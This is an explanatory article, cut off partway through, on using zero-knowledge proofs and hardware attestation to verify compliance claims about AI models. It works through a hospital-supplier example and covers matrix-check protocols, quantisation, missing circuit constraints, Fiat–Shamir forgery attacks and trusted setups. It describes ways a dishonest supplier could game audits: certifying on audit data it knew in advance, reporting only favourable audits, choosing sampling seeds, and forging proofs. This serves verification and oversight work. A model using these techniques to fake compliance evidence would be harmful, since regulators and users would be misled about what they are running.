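# Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation as evidence for compliance claims about AI systems, and their limits

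## Compliance claims and the two kinds of technical evidence for them

A compliance claim about an AI system is a statement that the system, or the company running it, meets a requirement, such as a law, contract or safety standard. Outsiders usually check these claims by reading the company's documents, testing the product or sending in auditors. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation can support some of these claims without opening the system to inspection. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows that a stated relation holds for some hidden data and reveals nothing else about that data. Hardware attestation is a signed report in which a machine records what software it loaded and with what security settings.

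Both ideas are older than the present interest in AI. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, a 2024 ACM Queue article by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, dates the defining paper on zero-knowledge proofs to 1985. It dates confidential computing, which uses attestation to protect programs running on other people's machines, to 2014. In AI governance, "attestation" is also used loosely for almost any assurance about a model's fairness or performance, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* gives both senses on one page. Here it always means the signed hardware report.

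### A supplier's four clauses

Suppose a supplier sells a hospital an AI system that answers clinicians' questions. The supplier tells the hospital and its regulator four things:

1. **Identity.** Answer y to prompt x came from model M.
2. **Test.** M scored at least 95% on a named safety test.
3. **Filter.** Every answer passed filter G, a program that blocks unsafe output.
4. **Closure.** The system has no outside connection except the hospital's.

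These claims differ in logical form, which determines what evidence could settle each one, even though a procurement checklist would list them together as items to tick.

The identity clause is about a single computation. It is true if running M on x, with any random choices fixed, produces y, so that M(x) = y. The test clause is about a longer computation of the same sort. It is true if running M on every item of the test T and grading the answers gives a score that meets the threshold, so that score(M, T) ≥ 0.95. Someone with the model and the inputs could repeat either computation and get a yes or a no.

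The filter clause means that G(a) = pass for every answer a that the system gave. Checking one answer is easy, but checking the clause also requires a complete list of the answers, and evidence about the first thousand doesn't show that the next one passed. The hospital can partly solve this by refusing to use any answer that arrives without its own evidence of filtering. It then has evidence about every answer it used, but none about answers that went to others.

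The remaining clause, closure, is the claim that something does not exist. Neither technique can establish it, roughly because an undeclared modem is not an input to any computation the supplier might prove and need not change the software that a processor reports.

### Why a supplier would want either kind of evidence

Testing would not get the hospital far in checking the identity clause. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), when a provider serves several versions of a model over the internet, users cannot tell which one is answering and may be getting a version that is cheaper to run than the one they paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) states that adversarial testing can expose safety problems but cannot verify that the served model is the expected checkpoint, meaning the particular saved version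 of the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). A provider could also deceive testers deliberately. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under test than on the road.

A supplier has reasons not to hand everything over. The weights are its main asset, and the training data may contain personal information or material that a contract forbids it to share. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the resulting conflict under the EU's AI Act, which requires evidence of compliance for high-risk systems, while the artefacts that would supply that evidence are the ones a company most needs to protect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential,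 but that outsiders are still right to distrust companies that assess themselves.

Their main remedy is independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Cryptography cannot replace most of these, since an interview, for example, cannot be expressed as a mathematical statement. But it can reduce how much an auditor must see or take on the supplier's word. Scaramuzza and colleagues claim a similarly limited role for their own system. It produces proofs of "well-defined computational statements", which an auditor then uses as one input to a decision about compliance.

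### Who makes the claim, who checks it and who acts on it

The **prover** is the party whose claim needs checking, here the supplier. The **verifier** checks a proof or appraises an attestation report. The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result. Here, the hospital uses it to decide whether to send patient data, and the regulator uses it to decide whether to allow the product. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party, though a hospital will probably pay a specialist to do the checking.

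*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for hardware attestation. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications. It calls the machine that reports on itself the attester. In one of its opening examples, which is close to ours, a healthcare system might refuse to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. The paper also separates trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice that someone makes about that system. The verifier reports on trustworthiness, or on the part of it that the evidence covers, and the relying party decides whether to trust the system. A hospital could accept every check as valid and still decline to buy because the evidence covered the wrong thing.

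### Five cryptographic terms

Both kinds of evidence use the same few tools.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from a file of any size. Finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible, which is why *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a hash to a fingerprint. If the supplier changes one weight in M, the hash of the weight file changes too.

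A **commitment** fixes hidden data so that any later change can be detected. For a model M, the supplier computes c = Commit(M; r), where r is a secret random number, and publishes c. Balan and colleagues give two key properties: c reveals nothing about M (hiding), and the supplier cannot later open c to a different model (binding). A bare hash is also binding, but anyone who can guess the data can hash the guess and compare, so the random number matters when the data is short or predictable. In the example, the supplier can use c to refer to "the model that took the test" without revealing the model.

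A **digital signature** is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows where the message came from and that nobody has altered it, but it does not keep the message confidential, according to the definitions in NIST's *digital signature*. It also does not show that the message is true, so if the supplier signs a false test score, the signature will still verify.

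A **certificate chain** lets a verifier check who or what a public key belongs to. Suppose a report arrives with a signature said to come from a particular make of processor. The verifier starts from a key it has already decided to trust, called the trust anchor, which is perhaps the chip manufacturer's. It then follows a sequence of signed certificates down to the public key for the report's signature. NIST formally defines this chain under the term *certification path*.

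A **nonce** is a value that a protocol uses only once. The regulator picks a random one and requires the supplier's machine to include it in its signed report. A report saved from last month, when the machine was in better order, will not contain it. According to NIST's *nonce*, such values are usually used to prevent this kind of replay.

### Proof and attestation compared

Russinovich and colleagues put the two techniques into one frame. Prover and verifier first agree on a property, which they write as a function that returns true or false. The function takes public inputs, which both sides see, and private inputs, or witnesses, which only the prover sees. For the test clause the public inputs are the commitment c, the test T and the threshold, and the witnesses are the weights W and the random number r. The statement is then

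there exist W and r such that Commit(W; r) = c and score(W, T) ≥ 0.95,

and the supplier has to convince the regulator that it knows such a W and r without handing them over.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier translates the function into a large set of equations and uses its hidden solution to produce a string that the verifier can check quickly. The main guarantee is **soundness**, which means that a prover with limited computing power can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. This guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions and on somebody having written down the right relation. If a programmer types 0.59 instead of 0.95, the proof will still verify, but it will prove a different claim from the one the regulator asked about.

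With attestation, the supplier runs an ordinary program inside a **trusted execution environment (TEE)**, a hardware-isolated area of a machine. The hardware measures the code that the TEE starts with and protects the TEE's memory from the rest of the machine's software. A **measurement** is a hash of that code or its configuration. In the version that Russinovich and colleagues describe, the program starts with the public inputs in its memory, reads the witnesses, evaluates the function and, only if the answer is true, requests a signed report from the hardware. The report is a signature over the program's identity and the public inputs, and it contains no trace of the computation. The verifier infers that the check succeeded from the fact that this program requests a report only on success.

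The verifier makes similar checks for both kinds of evidence. For attestation, it checks that the report comes from hardware it trusts, that the measured program correctly implements the property, and that the measurement of initial memory encodes the right public inputs. For a zero-knowledge proof, it checks that the proof is valid under the system's public parameters and that those parameters correctly encode the property and the public inputs. Only the check on the source of the evidence differs in kind, because attestation relies on a manufacturer's key and a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The verifier must review the property in both cases because the design hides the details of the run.

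Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, also treats attestation as a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof" and explains what goes wrong when the verifier cannot do that review. If the program is proprietary and the supplier provides only the expected measurement, a match shows that a program with that hash is running but not what the program does.

Russinovich and colleagues concede that "argument" or "evidence" may be a more accurate word than "proof" for both techniques, but the differences they list between the two are large. For example, if a cosmic ray flips a bit undetected, a TEE may sign a false result, whereas a zero-knowledge prover with the same fault will produce a proof that fails to verify. Physical attacks and flaws in the chip's design or supply chain also threaten the soundness of attestation, but they give a cheating prover no way to forge a zero-knowledge proof.

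Hardware has a partial advantage on privacy. A zero-knowledge proof hides the witnesses from people who see the proof, but the machine that produces it must hold all of them unencrypted. A TEE can also hide data from the company hosting it, and can take private inputs from several parties at once. This matters for the hospital because the weights are the supplier's secret and the prompts are the hospital's, and whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof of the identity clause has to hold both.

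TEEs can also run existing software, including programs that keep state and open network connections, while zero-knowledge systems natively handle only pure computations, with fixed inputs and an output. But the larger the program in the TEE, the more code the verifier has to trust.

In 2024 Russinovich and colleagues reported that recent TEEs add under 10% overhead to a computation, while producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. Checking was fast for both. A laptop verified an attestation report from Intel's SGX (about 2,355 bytes) in 27 milliseconds and one from AMD's SEV-SNP (about 640 bytes) in 13. The smallest zero-knowledge proofs were 64 bytes and took under a millisecond to check, and a compressed proof for a large computation was about 9 kilobytes and took about 100 milliseconds. All six authors work at Microsoft, which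 sells confidential computing, and their figures for producing proofs predate much of the work on proofs for neural networks. Still, there is little dispute that zero-knowledge proofs have the higher overhead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes them as the mathematically stronger option, but says the time and memory they need still depend heavily on the model's architecture and the length of its input. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for proving fair-lending metrics to bank examiners, industry today mostly uses TEEs to show compliance without revealing data, which means the examiner has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

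### Bounded claims

Each technique supports a **bounded claim**, which is a compliance claim limited to a specified computation or configuration, a specified time and stated assumptions. The supplier's clause is too loosely worded for either technique to support.

The test clause shows why the wording matters. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which a provider commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it passes an audit. They found that a dishonest provider who knew the audit data in advance could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on that data while it scored under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. They judged six of the nine published schemes they examined at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography had not failed, but the proofs established accuracy on only one dataset, and treating them as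 evidence about the deployed model required an unproved assumption. They propose auditing on data independent of both the model and its training data, so a careful test clause would state whether the supplier saw the questions before it committed to the model.

A related problem is selective reporting, since a supplier can run many audits and present only the ones that went well. Imamura therefore treats an attested verdict as evidence that a particular audit, under a particular configuration, produced the reported results, not as evidence that every audit passed. He advises relying parties to specify the audits they require instead of accepting whichever ones the supplier presents.

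A compliance claim also needs a time limit. Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want findings to include explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

A bounded version of the test clause might read: "The model behind commitment c, which we published on 1 March, scored at least 95% under grading program g on version 2 of test T, whose questions we first received on 2 March, assuming that the proof system is sound." A regulator can check each part of this sentence or decide to assume it. The identity clause can be bounded in the same way, by filling in the prompt, the answer and the commitment. The filter clause needs a defined set of answers, such as all those the hospital accepted in March. Closure is harder to reword. The supplier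 could list the connections that somebody examined and report that only the hospital's was in use, but that claim would not cover any connections missing from the list.

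## How a zero-knowledge proof checks a neural network's computation

To prove the identity clause, that answer y to prompt x came from model M, the supplier first has to turn it into an equation. Let W be the weights of M, let c be the supplier's published commitment to them, and let f be the public recipe for running a model of this kind: which matrices to multiply, in what order, and how the result becomes an answer. The supplier claims to know weights W and a secret random number s, the one that hides W inside the commitment, such that

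Commit(W; s) = c and f(W, x) = y.

Everyone can see c, x, y and f, but only the supplier can see W and s. The test clause takes the same form, with the test questions as x, the marking built into f and a pass as y.

A proof system for this relation has to be sound and keep W and s hidden. It should also be **complete**, meaning that a supplier who has a matching W and s can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. The hospital also needs **knowledge soundness**, a stronger form of soundness under which anyone who can produce an accepted proof must have a valid W and s. Formally, this means that an algorithm called the extractor could recover W and s from any prover that succeeds.

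Proving only that matching weights exist would be very weak evidence. If the commitment c is a 256-bit hash and the weights fill many gigabytes, a vast number of weight files share any given hash, and some of them almost certainly produce any output y the supplier wants. The statement "there exist weights that match c and give y" is therefore nearly always true. But nobody can find a second file with the same hash, so a supplier who *knows* matching weights must be using the ones it committed to.

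Most proof systems for neural networks are SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), whose proofs are short and consist of a single message. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) divide a SNARK into three algorithms. Setup turns a circuit, the set of equations that represents the computation, into a proving key and a verification key. Prove takes the proving key and the public and hidden inputs and produces a proof. Verify takes the verification key, the public inputs and the proof and returns yes or no. The equations usually hold over a **finite field**, which in the simplest case is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. A circuit over a field can only add and multiply, so everything else a neural network does has to be built from those two operations.

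### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model, so a proof system needs a fast way to check that a claimed product P equals AB. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. The verifier draws a random vector r and compares Pr with A(Br). For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, while computing AB in the ordinary way takes a billion.

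Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and do all arithmetic modulo 101, so that 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1 and so on. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. If the verifier draws r = (1, 3), then

- Br = (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31)
- A(Br) = (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193) = (85, 92)
- Pr = (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193) = (85, 92)

and the two sides agree. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, the last entry of Pr becomes 43 + 153 = 196 = 95 instead of 92, and the verifier rejects.

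The false entry is too large by 1, so it shifts the last entry of Pr by the second entry of r. The false product passes only if the second entry of r is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. No other false product has a higher chance of passing, because every false product has a wrong entry in some row. Whatever the other entries of r are, the errors in that row cancel for only one of the 101 possible values of the entry of r that multiplies the wrong entry.

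A 1 in 101 chance that a wrong result passes the check is too high when a supplier answers thousands of prompts a day, so real systems use much larger fields. With a prime near 2^128, the chance falls to about 1 in 3 × 10^38, which is negligible. Using twenty independent vectors modulo 101 would also work, but it would take twenty times as much computation.

This check works only if the prover fixes P before the verifier draws r. A prover who knows that r will be (1, 3) can add 3 to one entry and subtract 1 from its neighbour. The resulting product [[19, 22], [46, 49]] is false, but it passes every time because 46 + 3 × 49 = 193, the same result the correct product gives. Proof systems therefore make the prover commit before the random values are drawn, and several of the failures below come from getting that order wrong.

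This check alone hides nothing from the verifier, who has to multiply B by r and therefore sees the weights if B contains them.

### Sum-check: the same test without the matrices

The **sum-check protocol** keeps the random test and spares the verifier from handling the matrices. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point. To use it, the prover and verifier treat each matrix as a polynomial. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, so that P(0, 0) = 19 and P(1, 1) = 50, and define

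P(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)·19 + (1 − u)v·22 + u(1 − v)·43 + uv·50.

At the four corners this gives back the entries of the matrix, but it also has a value at every other point of the field. Define A and B as polynomials in the same way. Then P is the true product exactly when, for all u and v,

P(u, v) = A(u, 0)·B(0, v) + A(u, 1)·B(1, v).

Suppose the verifier draws u = 2 and v = 3. The claimed product gives P(2, 3) = 100, and the prover has to show that the right-hand side is also 100. It sends the polynomial g(t) = A(2, t)·B(t, 3), which for these matrices is 40 + 18t + 2t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, draws another random number, say t = 4, and computes g(4) = 144 ≡ 43 (mod 101). The last step is to confirm that A(2, 4)·B(4, 3) is also 43, which it is because A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16.

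If 51 replaced 50, P(2, 3) would be 106 = 5, and the prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the chance that a random t fails to expose the substitute is at most 2 in 101. The same method works for larger matrices, with one round for each doubling of the sum's length. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, many of these sums have 768 terms. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues pad the matrices with zeros so that their dimensions are powers of two. A sum of 768 terms therefore becomes one of 1,024 and takes ten rounds.

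The verifier still needs to learn the values 9 and 16. For the weights B, the supplier has made a polynomial commitment, which lets it later prove the polynomial's value at one chosen point without revealing the rest. It makes this commitment once and reuses it for every customer. The matrix A is the output of an earlier step in the network, so the claim A(2, 4) = 9 becomes a new claim about that step. The verifier works backwards in this way from the answer to the input, which it can see. This process is the core of the GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum), which Qu and colleagues build on.

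However, the coefficients 40, 18 and 2 depend on the weights, so a verifier who collected enough of them could start to solve for the entries of B. The standard remedy is to mix in random masking polynomials, so that the messages carry no usable information. Qu and colleagues say their protocol can incorporate this. Chaliasos and colleagues note that zero knowledge usually adds little overhead, but that some deployed systems omit it because their developers only want short proofs. The cryptographer Matthew Green complains in a 2025 post, *how to prove false statements part 2*, that people call such systems "ZK" when they are only verifiable computation. A supplier that wants to keep its weights secret should check that the masking is switched on, though the hospital's assurance doesn't depend on it.

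*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), a framework for a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, compresses matrix products without sum-check by packing each matrix into a polynomial in one random number z. To check the product of an a × n matrix and an n × b matrix, the circuit then needs on the order of an + nb equations instead of abn. Each step includes checks that its input equals the previous step's output, that the multiplication is correct and that the weights hash to the published commitment. Wang also says that the proof for a weight matrix can be reused in later multiplications. That proof contains values computed at z, so reuse seems to require keeping the same z, and a prover who knows z before choosing its output could use the (46, 49) trick. A reviewer would want to know how the system prevents this.

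### Rounding, tables and softmax

The matrices above held whole numbers, but a model's weights are floating-point numbers such as 0.3712. A field cannot hold these directly, so developers **quantise** the model by writing each real number v as S(q − z). In this formula, q is a whole number, S is a scale and z is an offset. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924 in units of 0.0001. To get back to units of 0.01, the model has to divide by 100 and round, which gives 19.

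Rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Earlier systems simulated it and similar steps with hundreds or thousands of equations each. Qu and colleagues instead let the prover supply the rounded result and have the circuit check it. The result 19 is right because

100·(2·19 − 1) ≤ 2·1,924 ≤ 100·(2·19 + 1) − 1,

or 3,700 ≤ 3,848 ≤ 3,899. Inequalities need care too, because the numbers in a finite field run in a circle and have no natural order. The prover therefore shows that the two gaps, 148 and 51, both appear in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 199. If it had supplied 20, the lower gap would be 3,848 − 3,900 = −52, which in a large field is a number with dozens of digits and isn't in the table. Cryptographers call this a **lookup argument**: a proof that every value in a hidden list occurs in a public table.

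These pieces are enough for a layer of a transformer, the architecture most language models use. A layer multiplies its input by several weight matrices, compares positions in the text with one another (attention), rescales the results (normalisation) and applies a fixed curve to each number (an activation function, which in GPT-2 is GeLU). Attention produces a row of scores, which the softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for score a_j is e^(a_j) divided by the sum of e^(a_k) over the row. Exponentials can't be written concisely using additions and multiplications, but a quantised score can take only a limited number of values, so Qu and colleagues tabulate the exponential of each one and look up every pair of input and output. They check the division by the sum, and the square root in normalisation, with further rounding checks. Some range tables would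 need more than 2^32 entries, so for those they use Lasso, a lookup scheme that splits each query into queries to much smaller tables.

### When the circuit and the served model differ

A proof about a quantised model covers a slightly different model from the one with floating-point weights. Quantisation schemes can also round differently. Suppose a normalisation step needs the square root of 60, which is about 7.75. Qu and colleagues' inequality allows the nearest whole number, 8, while the one Wang uses allows the largest whole number whose square doesn't exceed 60, which is 7. Two correct circuits for the same step can therefore give results that differ in the last digit, and a model repeats such steps many thousands of times. Qu and colleagues also replace GeLU with their own piecewise polynomial, which makes the computation easier to prove.

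*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of numerical precision among the main problems of modelling real numbers in finite fields. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy on GPT-2 and on Gemma 3, a later model from Google. But the identity clause isn't quite about average accuracy. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the next. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the two answers may have little in common after that point.

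So an honest supplier that serves the floating-point model to the hospital but proves the quantised one may be unable to prove the answer it gave. It can avoid this by serving the quantised model. Otherwise it has to change the claim, for example to "y′ is the answer of the quantised model behind commitment c", and explain how close y′ should be to y. For the test clause, the proof covers the score of whichever version the circuit describes.

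### Circuits with missing constraints

In the rounding check, the prover supplied a number and the circuit confirmed it. If the programmer writes code that computes the right number but forgets the equation that confirms it, an honest prover will still produce correct results and the software will pass its ordinary tests, but a dishonest prover can supply any number. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives an example in which an operation on 3 and 1 should yield 4, but the circuit also accepts 7 because one constraint is missing.

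Such gaps are easy to overlook because arithmetic in a field can be unintuitive. Suppose a circuit lets the prover supply the square root of 9 and checks only that the supplied number squares to 9. Modulo 101, both 3 and 98 pass, since 98 × 98 = 9,604 = 95 × 101 + 9. The test clause could fail in a similar way. A grading circuit might add up one mark per question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the circuit doesn't restrict each mark m to 0 or 1 by requiring m(m − 1) = 0, the supplier can enter 900 for one question and get all the others wrong.

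Chaliasos and colleagues counted how often people have found flaws of this sort in real systems. They collected 141 vulnerabilities from 107 security audits, 16 separate disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, covering 2018 to 2024. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 broke zero knowledge. They sorted them by the layer of the system at fault:

| Layer | What it does | Vulnerabilities | Of which break soundness |
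|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | states the computation as equations | 99 | 94 |
| Backend | implements the proof system | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | connects the proof to the application | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend | compiles programs into equations | 6 | 2 |

Missing or insufficient constraints accounted for 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities. The most common root cause, with 34 cases, was incorrectly translating ordinary program logic into equations. Another 25 came from unconstrained inputs, often because the programmer expected another part of the system to constrain them.

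These numbers don't give a failure rate, because they count the flaws auditors found and published but not the circuits without flaws. They also come mostly from blockchain systems, where large sums depend on the proofs and people pay for audits. Takahashi, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer to a rate in *zkFuzz*. They ran an automated bug-finder on 452 real circuits and found 85 bugs, 59 of them new. Developers had confirmed 39 of the new bugs and fixed 14. The paper also cites a missing constraint in zkSync, a payment system built on Ethereum, that would have let a malicious prover take about $1.9 billion.

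As of 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK, but they also point out that attacks are hard to notice in a system designed to hide its inputs. A supplier that exploited a missing constraint would leave a valid proof and little other evidence.

One response is to use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead of writing a new circuit for each application. A zkVM is a circuit for a whole processor, and it can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. Specialists write the difficult equations once, and many users share them. Specialists still make mistakes, however. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown soundness flaws in zkVMs in production use, all of which the maintainers have since patched. The compiler that translates the program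 for the virtual processor can also introduce errors. If it mistranslates, the proof is valid for a program that nobody intended to run, a danger that *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) discusses.

Tools exist that search for missing constraints, but they would probably be hard to use on a circuit as large as a transformer's. zkSecurity, an auditing firm, tried two such tools on 22 reproduced circuit bugs and noted that Picus, the one that attempts formal verification, might not scale well. A neural network's circuit repeats a small number of components many times, so reviewers could concentrate on those. The hospital won't do this review itself, but it can ask who did and whether they reviewed the version of the circuit used for the proof.

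### Replacing the verifier's random choice with a hash

So far, the prover has had to wait while the verifier draws random numbers. This is awkward for a supplier who wants to attach a proof to every answer, and it doesn't work for a regulator who wants to check the proofs next year. The **Fiat–Shamir transformation** removes the interaction. Wherever the verifier would draw a random number, the prover hashes everything so far, including the statement, the commitments and all its earlier messages, and uses the result as the challenge. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes. Hashing is meant to stop the prover from choosing its messages to suit the challenge, because changing any message changes the challenge unpredictably.

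Leaving something out of the hash can therefore let a prover forge proofs. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a case from September 2023, when auditors examined a verifier for Linea, a blockchain network, before its release. The verifier left two of the prover's last messages out of the hash that produced its final challenge. A cheating prover could compute the challenge first, then solve two linear equations for the missing messages. This almost always produced a proof that the verifier would accept, for any statement the prover chose. The flaw is a less obvious form of the mistake of revealing r before the prover has fixed P. The maintainers of the underlying software library published a fix the following month.

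A more worrying result concerns systems that hash everything they should. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, broke a standard system that combines the GKR protocol with Fiat–Shamir. They assume that the cheating prover chooses the circuit, and the circuit they construct works as follows:

1. It takes a hidden input and treats it as the circuit's own digest, the short fingerprint that goes into the hash.
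2. From this it computes γ, the challenge that would result if the prover claimed the output (0, 0).
3. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two numbers in the output always differ by 1, so the output can never be (0, 0). The prover claims that it is, and supplies the circuit's true digest as the hidden input. As with the matrices above, the protocol turns each pair of outputs into a polynomial, here a straight line, and compares the claimed line with the true one at the challenge point. The claimed line is 0 everywhere and the true line is γ − X, so they meet at X = γ, which is the challenge that the hash produces. If γ is 37, for example, the true outputs are 37 and 36, and the line 37 − X is 0 at X = 37. The prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly, and the verifier always accepts.

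Khovratovich and colleagues extend the attack beyond this strange circuit, which nobody would ask a supplier to prove anything about. Given almost any circuit and any chosen output, they build a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but has an accepted proof of the chosen output, even if the circuit doesn't produce it. Testing the second circuit would not reveal the change, however many inputs a regulator tried.

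Goldwasser and Kalai had already shown in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003) that some protocols become insecure under Fiat–Shamir whatever hash function is used, but they had designed those protocols to fail. The usual security argument treats the hash as a random function, and the new attack works because a real hash is a short program that a circuit can run. In a September 2025 post, *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the situation still highly contrived and doesn't expect it to lead to real-world breaks, though he accepts that it rules out general proofs of security.

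How contrived the attack is seems to depend on who writes the circuit. If the hospital's verifier compiles the circuit from a published description of the model's architecture, a cheating supplier has little room to insert anything. If the supplier delivers a finished circuit with many millions of equations, the attack's assumptions hold. Searching that circuit for a copy of the hash function wouldn't settle whether the supplier cheated, because recursive systems such as Wang's, which prove the correctness of many small proofs inside larger ones, routinely contain one for legitimate reasons.

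Khovratovich and colleagues suggest making the hash too complex for the permitted circuits to compute, or making the prover commit to more of the intermediate values, but they don't know whether either measure is enough. Polyhedra, whose proof system Expander is of the vulnerable type, added mitigations after Khovratovich and colleagues informed it of the attack. Qu and colleagues' system also combines GKR with Fiat–Shamir, but it commits to the rounded intermediate values, so the attack may not carry over to it directly. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call restricting the circuits highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large computations. They propose instead that the prover solve a puzzle before each challenge. Solving it takes more work than the whole circuit could perform,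 so the circuit can't predict its own challenge, while the verifier only has to check the solution. Their security proof covers three-message protocols with an idealised hash function, and they leave protocols with many rounds, such as GKR, to later work.

### Setup keys

Many SNARKs also depend on a setup step completed before any proof is made. In the common KZG scheme for polynomial commitments, somebody picks a secret number, publishes its successive powers in an encoded form that the prover can use but not decode, and then destroys the secret. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. Groth16, which has the shortest proofs, requires a new setup for every circuit, while PLONK can reuse one setup for many circuits. "Transparent" systems do not need a setup secret, but their proofs take longer to check.

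If the supplier ran the setup alone, the hospital has only the supplier's word that the secret is gone. Usually, many parties each contribute randomness in a ceremony, so that one honest participant is enough to protect the secret. It can be hard to tell from a description which kind of setup a system has. Systems often wrap one kind of proof inside another to make the result smaller, and Chaliasos and colleagues warn that the trust assumption is then that of the weakest component. Wang describes the DeepSeek framework as needing no trusted setup, but also as using a universal, updatable structured reference string, which a trusted setup normally produces. A verifier should get this clarified before relying on the framework.

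A verifier can have the wrong verification key even if no one has cheated. Each key encodes one circuit, so a verifier that still has the key for last year's safety test will accept valid proofs about that test. Once the public parameters exist, deriving the key from the circuit is deterministic, so the regulator can repeat the derivation, or have someone else repeat it, and compare the result with the key in use.

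### Where x came from and whether f is the right test

If the circuit has no gaps, the setup was honest, and the hash covers everything it should, the hospital knows that the committed model gives y on input x under the rule f.

If a clinician typed the prompt, the hospital can compare x and y with its own records. In Qu and colleagues' system, however, x is the matrix of numbers that the model's embedding table assigns to the text, so someone also has to check the conversion from text to numbers. The hospital can't do that if the supplier keeps the table secret. A regulator who receives a batch of proofs months later has less to check them against. A supplier could make up ten thousand easy prompts, run the model on them honestly and submit ten thousand valid proofs, none of them about a question a clinician asked. The problem that Luck and colleagues found with audit data that a provider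 knew in advance also comes from leaving x unexamined.

The scope of f also matters. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, whereas their own system certifies the whole output sequence. A proof about only the first token of a long answer would be valid for almost any continuation. Most services also choose tokens partly at random. If f takes a random seed and the supplier picks it, the supplier can try different seeds until the model produces an answer the supplier prefers, and the proof for that answer would still be valid. The hospital could prevent this by supplying the seed itself or by requiring the supplier to derive it from the prompt.

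A proof that f was computed correctly does not show that f measures anything worth knowing. Proving that a filter ran correctly is much easier when the filter only blocks a short list of forbidden words than when it recognises dangerous medical advice, so a supplier under pressure to produce proofs has a reason to prefer the word list. The regulator has to judge whether the filter and the safety test are adequate before it asks for a proof about either.

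## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, evaluation and training: results and costs

Even a correct circuit doesn't help the hospital if the supplier can't afford to run the prover, and in 2024 no supplier of a large language model could. An early system called ZKML needed about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-parameter GPT-2, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens a second for a model nearly five thousand times as large. Proofs of test scores are less advanced, and nobody has yet proved the full training of a large language model.

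### Proving that a model wrote an answer

Qu and colleagues' zkGPT, which passed peer review at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, cut the time to prove GPT-2's computation of one token to under 25 seconds. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take about two hours if every token needed its own proof.

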